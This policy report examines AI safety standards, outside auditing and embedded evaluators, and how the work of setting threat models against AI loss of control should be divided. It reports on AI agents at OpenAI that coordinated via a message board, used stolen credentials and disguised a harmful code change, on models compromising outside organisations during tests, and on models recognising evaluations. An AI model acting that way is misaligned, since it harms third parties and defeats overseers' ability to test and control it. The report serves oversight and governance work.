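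Industry's influence does not always weaken a standard. When NIST asked for comments on securing agents, the trade association TechNet (2026) recommended permissions tied to a specific purpose, strong containment and robust logs, which is similar to what independent security engineers recommend. Companies and outsiders are more likely to disagree over numbers, such as how many seconds a shutdown may take, or over whether a developer must tell victims about an incident.

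Government institutes can correct some of the imbalance by supplying their own experts and money. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) predicts that this will improve standards and speed up their development. Britain's AISI could probably supply both, but CAISSI would find it harder because sending even one specialist to an international committee takes time from its very small testing staff. Paying for victims' representatives and university researchers to attend would cost far less than testing a frontier model.

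Even with public money, a company could meet the letter of a standard while ignoring its purpose. Written procedures are the easiest part to fake. Technical tests can also be unreliable if the tasks are public, because a developer can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then behave well only on those tasks. Standards bodies can publish the method and let a trusted tester keep the tasks secret. NIST launched a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov. Secret tasks make cheating harder, but they do not help if the model detects that it is being tested, or if the developer submits a safer version than the one it uses internally.

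## Can outside auditors check the developers?

Outsiders can find problems that an AI developer has missed, but in 2026 the developer mostly decided whom to admit, what they could see and, to varying degrees, what they could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised much deeper access in the autumn, and Anthropic has so far come closer to providing it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

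### Testing a model, checking a claim and working inside the company

To judge whether the research agent might evade its operators, an evaluator needs to test the version the developer uses internally, with the same tools and permissions, and to read its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests that look only at a model's answers are becoming less reliable for this purpose, because models increasingly recognise them. Even a careful test may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

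An auditor checks a claim against a criterion. If the developer claims that it can stop every copy of the research agent within a minute, the auditor needs a complete list of running jobs (ideally from the cloud provider as well as the developer), the logs of past shutdowns, and permission to order a shutdown without warning. According to Brundage et al. (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and AI gets less rigorous scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

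An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with almost as much access as an employee, and is best placed to see what staff do. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about the agents' message board. An outside tester would not have known about that decision, and an auditor might have read the alert procedure and found nothing wrong with it. An embedded evaluator who could read the staff's messages might have asked why the test was still running.

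Deeper access also creates security risks, which RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) weighs against the benefits. Every laptop a developer gives to an outsider is another possible route to the model weights. Developers therefore have a good reason to restrict access, but they could also use it to block audits that might embarrass them.

### Who does this work?

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and whether they might cause harm inside the company that runs them. It does not take payment from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could keep non-public evidence out of the published version, but they had no editorial control.

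Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies whose models it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. One of its researchers worked under contract on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a company that sells model evaluations, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments.

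These organisations are tiny compared with the developers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that were relatively little known until the autumn. They also know one another well. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, for example, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* with Irregular's staff.

### Six days at OpenAI

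METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can learn a lot in a short time, but that this depends heavily on the company's cooperation. OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July and at first offered two days on its premises. It later invited the three investigators back twice, for two days each time.

During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

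They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after the first visit, they would probably have given a misleading account of how the agents cooperated.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had proposed. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked. The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

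OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

There was also far too much to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, they contained nearly two billion words in total. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish.

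The investigators therefore used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The investigators' agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies from their own agents, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. A model from another company might have been safer, though OpenAI probably wouldn't want to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

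Wijk and colleagues at METR acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, refusing a developer's money does not make an investigator fully independent if the investigator needs the developer's permission for access.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents. METR's proposal for a full investigation includes tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or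 months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What had developers put in place by December 2026?

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, a board committee and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks bad publicity but no legal penalty.

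The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Their concern is reasonable, since an evaluator may later work for a rival. But the training details a company wants to keep secret can also be the best explanation of why its model misbehaved.

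Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two research laboratories, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce would assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

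| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
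| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, with a broader assessment of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
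| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that, to limit leaks, METR's other staff cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

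Under its published principles, SecureBio controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, and developers may identify confidential information before publication. Anthropic's lowest tier gives the company more power than those principles give developers, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

Of the outside auditors' assignments at OpenAI, Apollo's is the most relevant to loss of control. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

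Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

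The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assignments are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of an evaluation team.

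OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. According to ITPro, it is giving assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is much more access than a public chat window provides, and it may well reveal serious faults in the models. But the critics are still right about the promise, because most of these assignments study the models rather than the company.

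OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to speak to outsiders. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Whichever side is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less, and talking to employees is one of the main reasons to embed one.

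### Which audits will the law require?

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further than the accord by legally requiring an annual audit from 2028. California legislators have considered two other approaches. Senate Bill 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405, as proposed the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help the state and customers avoid auditors with bad records, though it would not prove that an auditor was competent.

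Annual audits suit safeguards that change slowly. For example, an auditor could check who has the authority to stop an agent and whether the agent can alter its logs. But an auditor's opinion of a particular model would be out of date long before the next audit. The standard that auditors apply also matters, because they could approve a developer that consistently follows its own weak safety framework.

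### Who pays the auditor, and what else does the auditor sell?

Companies in many industries pay their own auditors, so a fee does not by itself discredit an audit. Other business between an auditor and the company it audits is more worrying. Anthropic has named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic says their first joint product is built around its coding tool, Claude Code. If Faculty concluded that Claude was unsafe, Accenture might find that product harder to sell. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

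*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be, and that their work moves the burden of proof away from those companies. The concern about independence is fair, but there is evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator.

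Irregular has a different conflict of interest, because it recommends services that it also sells. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations match Irregular's business. The experts they consulted ranked one of these, protocols for auditing AI companies, seventh in importance. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings, and two of the co-authors co-founded the company and own shares in it.

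The paper's safeguards went beyond disclosing the authors' commercial interests. RAND appointed peer reviewers with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, gave them the full disclosure before they began, and asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured those commercial interests. There is also a good argument for including Irregular, since the people who know how to test AI systems for security often do it for a living.

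Peer review of a paper cannot show whether a company runs its tests safely. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular said this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". It says it disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed all the relevant logs and made sure the affected parties were told. It is also expanding human review of what models do in its tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

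Security experts complained that Irregular's account left out important information, including the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular said that its audit was continuing and that it had waited for its customers to make their own disclosures. That explains why the account was delayed better than it explains why the total was missing. Irregular and the customers who hired it also have a commercial interest in how people understand the failure. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, so an organisation that neither built nor ordered the tests will report on at least some of what happened.

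### Are there enough qualified people?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025) found that few outside organisations could rigorously and securely assess the most advanced models. The Forum represents developers, who might prefer fewer compulsory audits, but the teams doing this work in late 2026 are small, which suggests that the report was right.

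Annual audits would not require very many people. If the Illinois law covers six developers and a thorough audit takes ten specialists four months, ten people could audit three developers a year and 20 could audit all six. Permanent teams the size of METR's at Anthropic, one at each developer, would require 36 people.

Recruiting even 36 could be difficult because AISI, CAISSI and the developers all want the same specialists. Rules to protect secrets also reduce the supply. Reuters reports that one proposal in the autumn talks would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

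METR's team of six may be too small to assess one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He expects it to find real problems in the areas it reaches and miss others. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement in the same article and hoped it would become standard. The team is a large improvement on having no outsiders with such access, but a lack of reported problems in an area it had no time to examine is not evidence that the area is safe.

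Some of the work does not need rare specialists. An experienced security auditor could check whether a test machine is offline, whether the research agent can write to its own logs, and how long it takes to stop the agent's jobs. Judging whether a model conceals its intentions is much harder. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are less accurate for a whole system than for a single model, and less accurate still for several agents working together. By 2028, Illinois may have enough auditors to check developers' permissions, logs and shutdown procedures, but it is much less likely to have enough who can judge whether a model would try to get around those controls.

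## How should the work be divided?

An auditor can test a developer's defences only after someone has decided what those defences must withstand. Deciding which threats to defend against, building the defences and testing them are separate jobs, and other industries have assigned them in different ways. Nuclear power, aviation and computer security are the most useful precedents for AI, though none fits well.

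### Nuclear power: the regulator describes the attacker

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described in its regulations the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. It calls this description the design basis threat. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says the NRC bases the threat on regular contact with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The attackers are a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly helped by an insider. The exact details are secret.

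The plant's owner then builds the defence. The NRC says its rule sets the result the defence must achieve, and each owner works out how to achieve it at its own site. The NRC reviews and approves the owner's security plans and stations resident inspectors at operating plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to assess its members' plants.

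Under this system, the company that pays the guards does not decide how many attackers they must be ready for. The description of the threat also limits what the company has to defend against. World Nuclear News reported that a revised description covered attacks by land, water and the internet, but not by air. The regulations also excuse owners from defending against an enemy state, which is the government's job.

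Changing the description can be slow. The NRC imposed new requirements by order in April 2003, 19 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2005 and published the final version in March 2007 (NRC, 2007). If a new leading AI model arrives every four months, about 12 would appear between the orders and the final rule. An AI regulator would therefore need something like the NRC's power to issue orders.

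The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The NRC can learn about armed attackers from soldiers, police and past attacks, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system trying to escape control. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be the attacker as well as the target, and next year's model may be much better at attacking.

The inspectors' position differs too, because a plant's owner cannot send the resident inspectors home, whereas METR's team works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. The nuclear industry's own body also had an advantage, because most plant owners in 1979 were local monopolies with little reason to hide good safety practices from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to hide theirs.

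### Aviation: the manufacturer certifies its own work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards a new aircraft must meet, and the manufacturer designs the aircraft. The FAA is also responsible for checking the design, but the law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. Most of what the public knows about how this worked for Boeing's 737 MAX comes from investigations after two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

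In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the employees who did this work for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts.

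Both crashes involved new flight-control software, which could react to a single faulty sensor. The FAA had certified the MAX as a variant of a 1967 aircraft, so the review focused on what had changed. Boeing's engineers treated the software as a small addition and did not fully examine its effects on the rest of the aircraft and its pilots. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a more capable model as an update to the last one. AISI did something similar when it applied an old judgement about internet access to newer models.

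The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. This is a reason not to judge an AI developer mainly by whether it followed its own safety framework.

Delegation sometimes worked. Aviation authorities around the world rely on it, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, and the FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep new and safety-critical work for itself. With the MAX, it delegated some of the work it should have kept.

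AI developers work under a weaker regulatory system than Boeing did. The FAA could refuse to certify the MAX and later grounded it, but no American agency has a general power to block an AI model's release or withdraw it from use. The FAA also had decades of engineering standards, and its experts could at least agree on what a safe aircraft has to do. An aircraft carries no passengers until it is certified, but an AI agent can attack another company during a test, so certifying the finished product would come too late to prevent the attack.

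### Computer security: a response centre without powers

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, began copying itself across the early internet. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that the internet had roughly 60,000 computers at the time, so the worm reached about one in ten. The network became so slow that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away.

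Nobody had specified what threat the owners of these computers should defend against. Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped universities share their fixes. Twelve days after the worm appeared, officials agreed to set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University.

DARPA (1988) announced that CERT would put victims in touch with experts and the authorities, and help the research community find and repair weaknesses. DARPA reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise to deal with every kind of computer and network. Owners still built their own defences, and CERT's announced role was to coordinate their responses rather than inspect their work.

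William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, told Communications of the ACM that the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to publish. They also expected other teams to follow. The Defense Communications Agency soon created a separate centre for its own network, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). An international forum founded in 1990 eventually linked 313 teams in 68 countries. Scherlis thought linking many teams was better than having one large team because "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently".

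A similar centre for AI would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were separately investigating the same stolen credentials. It could have told each company about the other's investigation before either had worked out what had happened.

The Morris worm left a copy of itself on every computer it infected, so universities could take it apart without its author's help. An AI agent usually leaves its victim with only traces of its actions. The developer keeps the model and the best records, and might be sued for sharing them. Repair is also different, because a software patch can close the hole that a worm used, but if the fault is in a model's training, the model may look for another hole after the first is patched.

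### What did a panel of experts want to do first?

The expert panel that Gekker and colleagues convened for *AI Security Priorities* ranked projects rather than institutions. Its top priorities need different kinds of organisation, so the ranking is still relevant to how the work should be divided.

The researchers began with five scoping interviews, having invited 30 people, and used them to draw up a list of 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, added more ideas and rated the importance of the resulting 68 projects. Seven further experts, from about 20 invited, estimated the effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing work. They combined the results in this formula:

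cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 scores 10 if nobody is working on it and 5 if one other group is.

| Published rank | By importance | Score | By cost-effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | Hub of AI security resources | 2.29 |
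| 2 | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports | 46.75 | Specifications for high-quality red teaming | 1.27 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | Incident response playbooks | 1.00 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | Threat models of AI attacking its host | 0.65 |

Governments have to lead on deterrence and on sharing classified intelligence, while developers can do much of the work on permissions and confidential computing. The most cost-effective projects are mostly documents, which a small organisation could start writing next month. Protocols for auditing AI companies had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74, but the published list omits them because they are also among the ten most important projects.

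The exact ranks don't mean much, because a single expert's rating can change them. The experts rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Changing one rating from 4 to 5 therefore adds 90 points to that expert's score for the project. If all 14 experts rated the project, its average rises by 6.4 points, which is enough to move secure code from fifth place to first.

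A different weakness of the cost-effectiveness ranking is that low estimates of effort and existing work can outweigh low importance. The resource hub came first for this reason, although its importance score, 8.75, was the lowest of the 20 that the researchers published. The search for existing work also missed confidential projects, and a project with no known competitor would score half as much if it actually had one.

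The panel came largely from its organisers' professional networks, and half the workshop's members worked in industry. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be biased and that individual judgements carry a lot of weight. The experts disagreed more about the deterrence strategy than about intelligence sharing, which scored almost as high. The exercise is reasonable evidence that experienced people consider these projects worthwhile, but it can't settle which of two closely ranked projects deserves the money, let alone whether a government or a company should be in charge.

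### Developers build and outsiders audit

A good way to compare possible arrangements is to give each the same job, which is to set the threat model that developers must defend against. For the research agent on the shared cluster, a demanding version might state that:

- the agent is as good at hacking as the best model anyone has tested;
- 1,000 copies of it can communicate with one another;
- a dishonest employee may be helping them.

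The developer would have to show that it could stop all the copies before any model weights left the cluster.

In the arrangement closest to current US practice, the developer writes its own threat model, builds the defences and invites outsiders to check them. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed outside evaluation, and the White House accord asks for it. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) gives a good reason to rely on private organisations. It argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because the most advanced research is concentrated in private firms and moves faster than regulation.

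The developer could finish the threat model in a few days and revise it whenever the agent changed. It would know the agent's permissions and the layout of the cluster, but it might not know that a foreign intelligence service had recruited one of its staff.

The strongest objection is that the developer can choose a threat its defences already withstand. In July, OpenAI assumed that each agent in its hacking tests would work alone. An auditor who accepted that assumption might have approved defences that failed once the agents found a way to communicate. An evaluator with enough access could publicly dispute the assumption, but could not make the developer change it.

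The industry could reduce this problem by agreeing on one threat model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes and sketches a consortium that would certify AI developers. Companies would feel some ownership of its rules and might follow them more willingly. But joining would be voluntary, so the consortium might set lenient requirements to attract members. For example, a developer that could not defend against 1,000 cooperating copies of an AI might argue for a threat model with only ten.

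### A partnership between developers and government

The experts ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance. Gekker and colleagues see them as a way to provide the intelligence, secure sites and expensive protection that companies could not arrange alone.

One estimate is that developers could reach RAND's third security level in about a year and its fourth in two to three years with private investment. The fifth would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies, which would put it in 2031 or later. The SL5 Task Force hopes developers will be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

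In a partnership with government, developers might use secure computing sites run by the Department of Energy, or let government hackers attack their defences with methods that private testers don't know. Governments could subsidise expensive protection or promise to buy AI services from companies that reach a given security level. They could also run pilot schemes to find out which requirements are feasible before making them compulsory.

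For the threat model, intelligence officers would describe how a foreign state might recruit an employee. CAISSI's testers and the developers would estimate how well an agent could hack and how many copies of itself it might run. Engineers could then point out requirements that no available chip could meet. A small group might agree in a few months on a first version, which would probably be better informed than one the developer or the government wrote alone.

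The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the White House to set clear roles for federal agencies and Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year. Under the assumptions used for the other proposed budgets, $84 million would pay for 105 specialists, enough to review a draft in detail instead of accepting the developers' figures.

The government could become too invested in its partners' success to judge them impartially. It might use their models for espionage, pay for their data centres and hope they stay ahead of China. RAND's study of such partnerships, which Gekker and colleagues cite, describes contracts that often last more than 20 years. The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can come to favour a manufacturer even without paying for its factories. The agenda suggests that a joint board might settle disputes, but the board needs members who gain nothing from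 a lenient decision.

Legal backing for the partnership also matters a great deal. Mitch and colleagues rate the security from purely voluntary collaboration as low, because each company decides how much to do. They give their highest rating to compulsory standards, which would also place the heaviest burden on industry. Under these standards, a new institute in the Commerce Department would register high-risk models, inspect developers, have government hackers test their defences and suspend operations if necessary. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about theft, misuse and compromise of AI systems, rather than loss of control specifically.

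### A government-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence before China does. Such a project might also make security easier. A government could build in a guarded location, vet every employee and delay a model for safety tests without losing customers to competitors.

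Officials could write the threat model themselves and use classified intelligence without worrying about who at a private company had clearance. They could then order the project's engineers to defend against it. If the engineers could not stop 1,000 copies in time, the project's leaders would have the authority to stop the work.

However, those leaders would also want the model to succeed. If they controlled both the threat model and the inspectors, they could assume a weaker agent whenever the project fell behind schedule, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to object. American nuclear power had a similar problem under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government-run AI project would need the same separation from the start.

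The government would also have to recruit many of its experts from AI companies and persuade Congress to pay for enormous amounts of computing power. Unless it took over or closed the private developers, they would continue with their own agents and threat models. A government that hesitates to regulate these companies is unlikely to nationalise them, though a disaster or a war could change that.

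A smaller version is much easier to justify. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that DARPA could investigate secure environments and communication protocols for AI agents. The government could, for example, own an isolated testing site and let several developers use it. The most advanced models would stay in private hands, but the government would gain practical experience for writing a threat model.

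### An international body

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that leading scientists called in 2026 for a new international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks. One reason for such a body is that an AI agent can cross a border in seconds. Another is that if each country set its own threat model, a developer could move its riskiest work to the country with the weakest requirements.

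Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends starting with the existing network of government AI institutes. Teams of experts from allied countries could help each other diagnose and contain a serious incident, as doctors from several countries do in an epidemic. Some experts want to go further and create a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Chatham House thinks a formal international organisation might be possible later, but that the network is a better place to start in the current political climate.

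The network could probably agree on a short common threat model, which might require every developer to assume that an agent will try to copy itself and that the copies may cooperate. Agreeing on how many copies to assume could take years. Governments would be much less willing to share what they know about each other's spies, so the section on dishonest employees would stay vague.

Governments can do some of this work in advance. American officials and their partners drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before there was enough political support to adopt it. When countries reached agreement at Kigali in 2016, they already had a draft to work from. A draft threat model for AI could likewise be ready if a major incident changed governments' minds.

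The strongest objection to an international body is that it would depend on the countries and companies it was meant to oversee. Chatham House accepts that multilateral talks are too slow for an emergency and that private companies hold most of the information. It thinks a binding global agreement on preventing crises with autonomous systems is decades away at best. In 2026 the American government blocked foreign testers from examining American models, which suggests it might treat international inspectors the same way. An agreement that included the United States but not China would still have some value, but it would leave out many of the remaining developers.

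### The four arrangements compared

The ratings in the table are judgements of how each arrangement would probably perform on the five tests of capacity and mandate in the next few years.

| Arrangement | Access | Expertise | Resources | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build, outsiders audit | Complete for developers, by invitation for auditors | Strong on AI, weaker on foreign spies | Large for developers, small for auditors | Developers control their own systems, and auditors can only criticise | Weak when developers choose the threat, better when auditors can publish freely |
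| Public-private partnership | Good if contracts or laws guarantee it | The best mix of AI and intelligence experts | Potentially large, if Congress pays | Weak if voluntary, strong if the law lets an agency inspect and suspend | Fair at best, because the partners need each other |
| Government-run project | Complete for its own models, little for private ones | Strong on intelligence, but needs AI experts from industry | Potentially very large, but needs political support | Strong over its own staff | Weak unless a separate body inspects it |
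| International body | Only what countries and companies allow | Good if national institutes lend their staff | Small at first | Weak without a treaty | Fairly good towards any one company, weaker towards powerful members |

No single arrangement does well on all five tests, but a country can combine parts of each. The most important choice about the threat model is who has the final say on it, because everyone involved has some reason to prefer that it describe an easier or harder threat.

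### Who should have the final say?

A government body should have the final say on the threat model, after hearing from developers and intelligence agencies. The technical facts come mostly from developers, but deciding how much danger the public should accept is not a technical question. If the research agent escaped, the cloud provider's other customers and the public could be harmed by a risk they had no part in choosing.

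The developer should then choose its own defences, as nuclear plant owners do. One company might put the agent on an isolated network, while another gives it fewer permissions and watches it more closely. Independent evaluators would test whether either approach withstood the official threat, and should be free to say that the official threat was too weak. A response centre modelled on CERT, without the power to issue fines, could help victims and share warnings.

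The most serious objection is that an official threat model could be out of date before anyone used it. A developer might then defend itself against last year's agent and cite its compliance when a newer one escaped. This is a good reason to divide the document into a stable part and one that changes quickly. The stable part could require developers to assume that agents may be hostile, cooperate with each other and get help from an employee. The other part would contain the numbers, such as how many copies of an agent to expect and how long a hacking task they can complete. The body responsible could update these by order after tests of a major new model. The whole document should set a minimum, and a developer that knew of a worse danger should have to defend against that too.

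Developers would object to paying for protection against every attack that a powerful state could mount. They would have a fair argument, because the owners of nuclear plants do not have to defeat an enemy army. But developers can't ignore a state's hackers and spies, who are among the most likely thieves of their weights. Developers could pay for defences up to a published level, while the government shares the cost above that level and takes responsibility for deterring other states.

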